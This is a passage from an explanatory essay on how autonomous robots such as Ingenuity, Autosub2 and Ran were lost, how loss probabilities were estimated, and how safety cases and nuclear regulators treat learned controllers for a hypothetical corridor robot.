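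Recovery seemed possible because engineers had already freed Spirit's twin, Opportunity, from a sand ripple. But Opportunity had six working wheels, whereas Spirit had been dragging a failed wheel since 2006 and lost the use of another during the attempts to free it. In January 2010 NASA stopped trying to move Spirit. The rover could no longer tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and it last made contact that March. A limit set for a fully working robot may be too loose after a part has failed, so the corridor team should decide beforehand which limits to tighten if a leg motor weakens.

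In January 2024, the Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars because it could no longer determine its speed. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), its navigation software tracked features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. Engineers had designed the software for flat, pebbly terrain, which was enough for the five test flights they had planned. By the 72nd flight, the helicopter had reached steep sand ripples with few features to track.

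SpaceNews reports that the helicopter's navigation began to perform worse on Flight 70, though still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, navigation problems triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times its design limit and so with 25 times the kinetic energy. It appeared undamaged, and the team planned a short vertical hop to find out where it was.

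The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and hovered. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features. In the most likely sequence, the helicopter again landed with a high sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and rocked, and the sudden movement broke all four rotor blades. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, does not rule out fatigue or unseen damage from the previous landing.

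The helicopter's fallback was to land, but landing depended on the same speed estimate that had failed. Requiring a minimum number of tracked features could have prevented flights over bland sand while the helicopter was still above rocks. After Flight 71 that rule would have come too late, since any flight out had to start from the sand, and staying put would also have ended the flying. Recovery was impossible because nobody could replace a blade. The corridor robot would have a similar problem if its retreat relied on the camera after dust had covered it. Its fallback controller should be able to use other sensors, such as those in its leg joints.

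### The loss of Autosub2

On 16 February 2005, the uncabled autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbulisen, a floating Antarctic ice shelf. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) places it beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea. A ship cannot follow a vehicle there, and radio does not reach it.

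The board of inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 had no wreck to examine, so it could only estimate how likely different failures were. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely. A vehicle that aborts in open water can rise to the surface and report its position, but one that aborts under an ice shelf ends up pressed against the ice.

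The inquiry concluded that the fault most probably arose in manufacture or assembly (52%), followed by maintenance (25%), design (14%), operations (7%) and outside causes (1%). It recommended paying particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring. An inspection before the dive might have found a bad connector, much as the last check at Fukushima found the pipes in the wrong order, but limits on the robot's speed or location would not have stopped one from cutting the power. The team had followed sound engineering practice but had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or risk, which the inquiry considered a major management weakness.

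### From old faults to a probability of loss

The team in Southampton responded with a method that relies on judgement as much as on statistics. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes it for a wider audience. The team had no long record of losses under ice shelves, so it could not simply count how often vehicles came back, but it did have a log of everything that had gone wrong with Autosub3 in open water.

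The team asked outside specialists to estimate the probability of losing the vehicle if each of those faults occurred in each of four environments: open water, coastal water, sea ice and an ice shelf. Earlier estimates had come from Griffiths, who was close to the development team and had at first allowed only the answers 0 and 1. This time each expert answered alone, whereas the inquiry had gathered experts to agree on a single figure, which risks groupthink.

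In Brito and Griffiths's study, eight outside experts judged 63 faults. On average, they gave a fault about a 2% chance of causing a loss in open water and 26% under an ice shelf. The experts disagreed widely, with individual averages for the ice shelf ranging from 7% to 39%. Brito and Griffiths therefore divided them into optimists and pessimists for each environment and built a separate model from each group's mean judgement. For the ice shelf, two experts counted as optimists and six as pessimists.

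Some of the faults they considered most dangerous were in equipment meant to save the vehicle. A recovery line had come loose, wrapped round the propulsion motor and jammed it. The optimists gave this a 98% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, and the pessimists 83%. In another case, an abort followed a network failure, and the abort system could not reach the depth controller for 403 seconds. In a third, a new steering motor seized and overheated on its first use, possibly because someone had set its current limit to 3 amps instead of 0.3.

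The next step turns these judgements into a chance of surviving a given distance. The team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics:

S(r) = the product of (1 − pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults before distance r,

where pᵢ is the judged probability that fault i causes a loss and nᵢ is the number of entries in the record that reached at least that distance. If a fault occurs at 20 kilometres, ten entries reached that far and the experts give it a 60% chance of causing a loss, the survival probability falls by a factor of 1 − 0.6/10, or 0.94.

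In the optimistic model for the ice shelf, the survival probability fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 kilometres but only 0.02 over the next 70. Many faults appear early, so a team can reduce the risk by first running and monitoring the vehicle in open water, where the ship can pick it up if a fault appears.

### How the figure decided which missions went ahead

The centre's director, as the vehicle's responsible owner, set the highest acceptable probability of loss for each set of missions under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The engineers calculated the probability of loss, and if it exceeded that limit, they had to reduce the risk or drop the missions. The minimum set included three 60-kilometre trips under the ice, and the desirable set added three of 120 kilometres. Fast ice, which is sea ice attached to the coast or glacier, would make either set more dangerous.

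| Set of missions | Acceptable risk of loss | Estimate without monitoring | Open-water monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no fast ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, fast ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Desirable, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desirable, fast ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The lower figure in each range comes from the optimists and the higher one from the pessimists. Every estimate was above the director's limit. The team redesigned an actuator that had flooded during one mission, removed that mission's faults from the calculation, and introduced the monitoring distances in the last column. It also assumed ten further short trips without a fault. Brito and Griffiths do not state whether the monitored missions would also have satisfied the pessimists.

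There was no sea ice when the ship arrived in January 2009. The first three missions under the glacier succeeded. On the fourth, the collision avoidance failed and the vehicle struck the ice about 55 kilometres in. Its nose was damaged, but it navigated back to the meeting point on its own. The same mission had mapped a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the lead scientist wanted two more trips to study it.

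Three of the centre's own specialists put the chance of losing the vehicle in such a collision at 58%. The engineers added this to the model and fitted a smooth curve, a Weibull function, to the results:

S(x) = e^(−(x/3055)^0.5716),

where x is the distance in kilometres. This gives a 91.1% chance of surviving 48 kilometres and an 86.8% chance of surviving 100. If the vehicle has already covered 48 kilometres under observation without being lost, its chance of reaching 100 is

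0.868 / 0.911 = 0.953.

The remaining risk was about 5% per mission, or 9% for two. The director received these figures and authorised both missions, which succeeded. The first followed a safer plan in which the vehicle measured its movement against the seabed and stayed away from where the glacier meets the ground.

The calculation gives 5% only if the 48 monitored kilometres count towards the 100. If the vehicle travels 100 kilometres under the ice after the monitoring, the same curve gives 8% per mission and 15% for two missions. Because the curve's exponent is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls with distance, and at 100 kilometres it is a little over a third of the risk at 10. If the exponent were 1, the risk per kilometre would stay constant and a monitored run would not reduce it.

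A more serious weakness is that almost all the faults in the model came from open water. The experts could judge how a known fault would develop under ice, but the log could not include faults that occur only under ice. The collision was such a fault, and it happened far beyond the monitoring distance. Similarly, walking the robot around outside the corridor for an hour could reveal a loose connector, but not that the robot can't detect a hole in wet grating.

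The two successes do not confirm the estimate either, because even if the true risk was 20% per mission, there was a 64% chance that both would succeed. The calculation was still useful because the team had to state its assumptions to do it, and the result showed that monitoring was worth the time and gave the director a reason to refuse the original plans. In total, Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the glacier.

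### Ran and accepted risk

Ran, a seven-metre underwater vehicle from Sweden, vanished under the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica in early 2024, on the last planned dive of the expedition. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but Ran's owner, the University of Gothenburg, has since said it happened in January. Ran's route was stored in its memory, and the ship had no continuous contact with it under the ice. When Ran did not appear at the meeting point, the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

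The team had built up its missions in stages, working first near the seabed outside the ice and only later sending the vehicle close to the underside of the shelf, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. In 2022 the vehicle covered more than 1,000 kilometres under the shelf in 27 days without being lost, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. By the rule of three, 1,000 kilometres without a loss still allows a loss rate as high as 3 per 1,000 kilometres, which would mean a 26% chance of losing the vehicle on a 100-kilometre dive.

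Nobody knows which limit might have saved Ran. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, suspects that it got into trouble and something then prevented it from getting out. Its replacement, due in the winter of 2026/2027, will have "more robust decision support for emergencies" and better navigation, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. These improvements are sensible, but they don't show what went wrong.

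Wåhlin said that the team had known it could lose the vehicle, and that she preferred losing it this way to leaving it in a garage. Taking that risk is defensible when the data are valuable and the loss falls mainly on the owner and the insurer. The Southampton method treats acceptable risk similarly. Griffiths and Trembanis derive it purely from financial considerations, including the vehicle's cost, its use to date and the owner's willingness to take risks.

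That calculation would be wrong for the corridor because it leaves out how a blocked route would affect the plant. The plant's operators should therefore set the acceptable risk, but they can accept a risk only if somebody has identified it. Ran's team knew it might lose the vehicle, whereas Ingenuity's team apparently did not recognise that a short test hop could end in the same hard landing as the previous flight.

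### Near misses and missing totals

Case reports cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because people report losses more readily than near misses. Suppose dangerous faults lead to five losses and 50 near misses, and operators publish all the losses but only five of the near misses. A reader would conclude that half of dangerous faults end in a loss, when the true share is 9%. Quince's last mission is well known, but there is no public count of how often robots have freed a caught cable.

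Totals are also scarce. Griffiths and Trembanis looked for some to help their experts, but had limited success. They learned that the makers of Seaglider, a small ocean glider, had lost eight of the first ten vehicles and two of the next twelve. The improvement is large, but the later gliders may have spent less time at sea. They believed that none of about 150 vehicles from another manufacturer, Hydroid, had been lost for good, although one had been missing for ten months before somebody found it, essentially intact. A list of accidents would include the Seagliders but not the Hydroid vehicles.

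Hindsight makes missing limits look more obvious than they were. A slope limit that would have prevented Dante II's fall might also have kept the robot out of the crater. To judge a limit fairly, engineers would have to apply it to successful missions too and count how many it would have stopped.

None of the robots in these cases used a learned controller, so their losses do not show whether learning makes a loss more or less likely. They are better evidence about cables, fallbacks and entry conditions, which a learned controller would also need. The most useful step for learned controllers would be to keep a fault log like Southampton's. During rehearsals, the corridor team could record the distance walked and every slip, safety-filter intervention and call for help. Outside experts could then judge what each event would have led to where nobody could reach the robot.

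## Safety cases and what regulators accept

The corridor team now has a proof about its safety filter, a checked set of decision rules, results from rehearsals and a log of faults. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies opening the door. The safety case joins the evidence into one argument, which people outside the team can check for gaps. At a British nuclear site, the dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for the site) writes the case and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses it. The law mostly sets goals, so the dutyholder must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" but can choose how.

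This leaves room for learned controllers, although ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) notes that nuclear sites have deployed AI in only a few places, and rarely for safety-related work. To find out what a safety case would need, ONR and the Environment Agency ran a regulatory sandbox in 2023, in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses before anyone applied for permission. One use was a glovebox in which robot arms would process highly radioactive material, keeping operators out of high-risk areas. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024) describes writing a safety case for such a glovebox.

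The sandbox report, ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, includes the consultancy Adelard's outline of a mock safety case. The case's three main claims are that the requirements are adequate, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will go on meeting them. For the corridor, the questions are whether the team has listed the right hazards, whether the robot stays within its limits on the day, and whether it still does so after a repair or several hours of radiation.

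### A short case for the corridor robot

The main claim of a safety case might read, "Sending this robot in once to turn this valve creates less risk to people and their surroundings than sending workers in, steering a simpler robot by hand or leaving the leak alone." The claim covers a single entry because the robot, the floor and the dose rate may have changed by the next one.

| Hazard | Barriers | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
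|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls into a hole and blocks the corridor | Speed limit and safety filter | Proof for the filter, braking tests on wet steel | Sensors may miss a hole, or grating may give way |
| Arm breaks the pipe | Torque limit, isolation valve further up the pipe | Tests on a similar corroded valve, plant records | Nobody has measured this pipe's strength |
| Robot turns the wrong valve | Hold point for the operator's confirmation | Rehearsals with unlabelled valves | The operator may make the same mistake |
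| Link fails during the turn | Lost-link response chosen by plant engineers | Model checking, rehearsals with the radio off | The leak may change while the link is down |
| Robot cannot get out | Battery and dose limits, a second robot on standby | Fault log with expert loss estimates | Debris may fall behind the robot |
| Robot carries contamination out | Sealed suit, closed outer door, washing area | Inspection of the suit, measurements at the exit | The suit may tear inside |

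The learned controller is not one of the barriers. Some of the most valuable barriers are part of the building and would work with any robot. For example, if plant staff can shut an isolation valve upstream, a broken pipe releases only what is already in it.

Barriers are much less useful if one fault can disable several of them. Suppose the learned controller heads for a hole, and the filter fails to stop it 1% of the time. If both rely on the same camera, and dust blinds that camera on 5% of missions, the chance of a fall is

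0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%.

Improving the filter can reduce the chance of a fall by less than one percentage point. A separate sensor, such as a probe that presses on the floor ahead, could reduce it far more. If that sensor independently missed one hole in ten, the chance of a fall would drop to about 0.6%.

Farrell and colleagues describe a project that looked for such shared faults in drones for inspecting underground mines. The drone has to retrace its path and land safely when it loses its signal. The hazards included collisions and, at worst, a fire or explosion. The researchers combined an analysis of dependent failures with tests in a laboratory and a simulated mine.

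### Why the case does not rely on the learned controller

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), suggests that conventional systems should limit what an AI component can do, so that trust rests on the design of the whole system. The main reason is that no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, and such components are too complex for testing alone to give much assurance.

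The 2023 sandbox group reached the same conclusion about the glovebox. They did not think it was possible to put a reliability figure on the AI component, and thought that trying to could encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure would have serious consequences, they recommended assuming that the AI component's probability of failure is "set to 1". The most important change they identified was therefore to make the box strong enough to withstand the greatest force a faulty arm could apply. Another option was to reduce the arm's force, which is more practical in the corridor because nobody can strengthen the pipe first.

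This assumption makes the case simpler, but the quality of the controller still matters. Suppose the filter fails to correct one dangerous action in 1,000. If the controller proposes one such action during a mission, the chance that it gets through is 0.1%. If it proposes 50, and the filter's failures are independent, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.

A poor controller therefore uses up the protection that the filter provides. The three regulators give a similar example, in which an AI program recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine. The program does not directly control the reactor, but if the turbine shuts down more often, the reactor's protection system has to act more often. The corridor case should therefore include a limit on filter interventions, such as ending the mission after the third.

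The same paper classifies AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have. The corridor robot's functions fall into both high-consequence categories. An operator has time to check a program's choice of valve, but nobody can check the robot's movement in time when it places a foot beside a hole. For that movement, either the controller must work or something more robust must make up for its failure.

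In 2021, Luckcuck and colleagues, including co-authors from ONR, published principles for autonomous systems in hazardous environments. One is that autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that follows from this principle. A program that reasons with explicit rules makes the main decisions, and machine learning handles only narrower jobs such as recognising objects. An inspector could ask why the robot can't go to a certain point, and the program would test the instruction without carrying it out, then report which rule forbids it. The design had not yet been built. It would help an inspector check the corridor robot's rule against touching an unconfirmed valve, but it could not explain why a neural network mistook a hole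 for a puddle.

### Human control

None of these documents is binding. The three regulators present their paper as neither requirements nor guidance, and both sandbox reports include disclaimers that they do not represent a formal regulatory position. These documents still indicate what an assessor is likely to ask.

The 2024 paper asks developers to consider how a person or the AI recognises that the person needs to intervene, how control passes to the person, and "when and how control can be returned to the AI". It also warns that too much trust can make operators complacent. The 2023 group wanted operators to start out distrusting the AI, but expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. An operator who has to write a report after every intervention may hesitate to press stop, so the corridor team should not require operators to justify stopping the robot.

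After a fault, ONR and the Environment Agency want the system to enter a safe state automatically, with "sufficient time allocated for the operator to make an informed decision". A glovebox arm can usually hold still while the operator decides, but the corridor robot in the earlier example had only 15 minutes, and a half-turned valve may have no safe state. The safety case has to include the safe state for each step, how long it stays safe, and evidence that an operator can make the decision in that time.

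### Changes after approval

A controller that keeps learning after approval can change its behaviour. The 2023 group recommended that "AI algorithms should be locked down", with formal control over any modification. They thought continuously learning systems could be aids with no safety role, but would be hard to justify in other roles. Self-learning could also conflict with current guidance on the British licence conditions that cover operating instructions and modifications to existing plant.

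Even when a system's program is locked, its surroundings can change, as they do on every mission for an emergency robot. The group advised dutyholders to assume that the old training data are inadequate when a system moves to a new operation, unless they can show otherwise.

ONR takes a proportionate view of smaller changes, noting that "not every change requires complete revalidation". For the corridor robot, that might mean:

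| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New battery of the same model | Check the charge and the gauge |
| Longer gripper | Repeat the balance and force tests |
| Controller retrained after a fall | Repeat the rehearsals and restart the test count |
| Floor more slippery than the case assumes | Stop, then lower the speed limit or withdraw |

### The 2026 sandbox

ONR's second sandbox finished in March 2026 and covered programs that interpret images, not mobile robots. In both main applications, engineers train the program on labelled examples and then freeze it. The participants found no fundamental reason the concepts would be incompatible with British regulation, but whether a system meets the requirements will depend on its detailed design.

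One program that would examine X-ray images of welds has a target of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. It would meet this target by finding all of 29 independent test defects, since a program with a true detection rate of 90% would find them all only 4.7% of the time. The same standard would be far too low for a hole detector with no other barrier behind it, because the detector would be allowed to miss one hole in ten.

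Another program would pick out particular items of nuclear waste, and a conventional gamma detector would then measure them. The program's detection performance was about 80%, while the existing manual process makes no errors in assigning waste. The detector can catch an item the program wrongly selected but, as ONR describes the arrangement, does not check items the program overlooked. The corridor case needs the same scrutiny, because an operator who reviews every hole the software reports still won't catch the holes it missed.

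ONR also summarises research that it commissioned and published in April 2026. The researchers found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that sites could use AI in a wide range of applications alongside other technology. International guidance is at an earlier stage. ONR describes *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a broad introduction. In April, a group that ONR chairs was still preparing a further IAEA document on safety and security.

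### Rules written for places with people

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for products rather than for individual sites. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

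The rule makes sense in a warehouse, where an unsupervised machine could run somebody over. Read literally, it would also forbid the corridor robot from walking out after losing its link. The regulation exempts machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. That exemption might allow the robot to retreat in a reactor building, but it would not cover a collapsed tunnel.

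The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could apply to a hole detector that keeps learning and feeds its detections to the safety filter, but probably not to a walking controller with no safety function.

ISO 17757, a standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers a setting more like the corridor, since mine operators can keep people out of the area where the machines work. However, this protects only the people who would have been in that area, because a robot that breaks a pipe there can still release something that spreads beyond it.

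Critics therefore have a point that rules for shared workplaces fit empty sites badly, because a rule that stops the robot whenever supervision fails may increase the risk to everyone outside. The best reply is that a goal-setting system can accept an unsupervised retreat if the dutyholder shows that it is safer than stopping. However, this gives the dutyholder more to prove, and the reply is weaker where the law prescribes the stop. The safety architecture that Benjumea and colleagues tested does not solve this problem, as they consider it best suited to bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards.

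### Cases that confirm what their authors want

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, supports her argument. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fire, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was already safe.

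The corridor team would be under similar pressure, with a leaking valve and a robot ready at the door. Its hazard table has a column for remaining doubt, but people can fill that in without letting it affect their decision. For each claim, the team should also write down what would make them withdraw it. For instance, if the robot slips during its first test stop, the filter's braking value may be wrong and the robot must come out.

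Someone who did not build the robot should also write the case against letting it enter, with access to the same logs as the builders. Supporters of safety cases can reasonably say that a written argument is easier to challenge. A list of passed tests, for example, would not show that two safety barriers depend on the same camera.

Regulators who help to develop an argument in a sandbox may find it harder to reject later. To address this, ONR says an independent team will assess any real application. This precaution is necessary, but companies may still present a favourable sandbox report as a form of approval.

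### The risk of waiting

A demanding safety case takes time to write, and the hazard remains in the meantime. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation, criticised huge delays and rising costs, "often for marginal benefit". That criticism concerned nuclear programmes in general, so it does not show that checks on robots are excessive. ONR expects dutyholders to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of a system, including the benefits of using AI.

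For the corridor, suppose the leaking valve has a 1% chance each day of causing a serious release. If the robot enters now, it has a 4% chance of causing a release itself, a 70% chance of closing the valve and a 26% chance of failing without further harm. Two days of rehearsal reduce the 4% to 2%, and ten days reduce it to 1%, with the chance of success rising by the same amount. If the robot makes only one attempt, the chance of a release within 30 days is:

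| Decision | Chance of a serious release |
|---|---|
| Never enter | 26% |
| Enter now | 11% |
| Rehearse for two days, then enter | 10% |
| Rehearse for ten days, then enter | 15% |

A short rehearsal slightly reduces the overall risk, but a long one increases it. In general, preparation is worth extending only while each extra day reduces the risk of the entry by more than it increases the risk from the valve.

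When the hazard is stable, however, a short delay can be safer than entering now. If the daily chance of a release is 0.01%, leaving the valve alone for 30 days carries a 0.3% risk, compared with about 4% for entering now. Over ten years, the same daily chance adds up to about 31%, so the team can take months to prepare but can't safely delay indefinitely. The daily risk of leaving a hazard in place may be as uncertain as the risk from the robot, so the safety case should give a range for each and check whether the decision changes within those ranges.

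Much of the delay is avoidable, because a plant can write most of the case before any accident. It can have the hazards, the barriers and the filter's proof ready for review, with blanks for the dose rate, the condition of the floor and the strength of the pipe. After an accident, the team would fill in the blanks and the plant's director would decide. If nobody can supply a value for the pipe's strength, the robot can still go in to take pictures, with its arm folded and the turning step removed from its plan.
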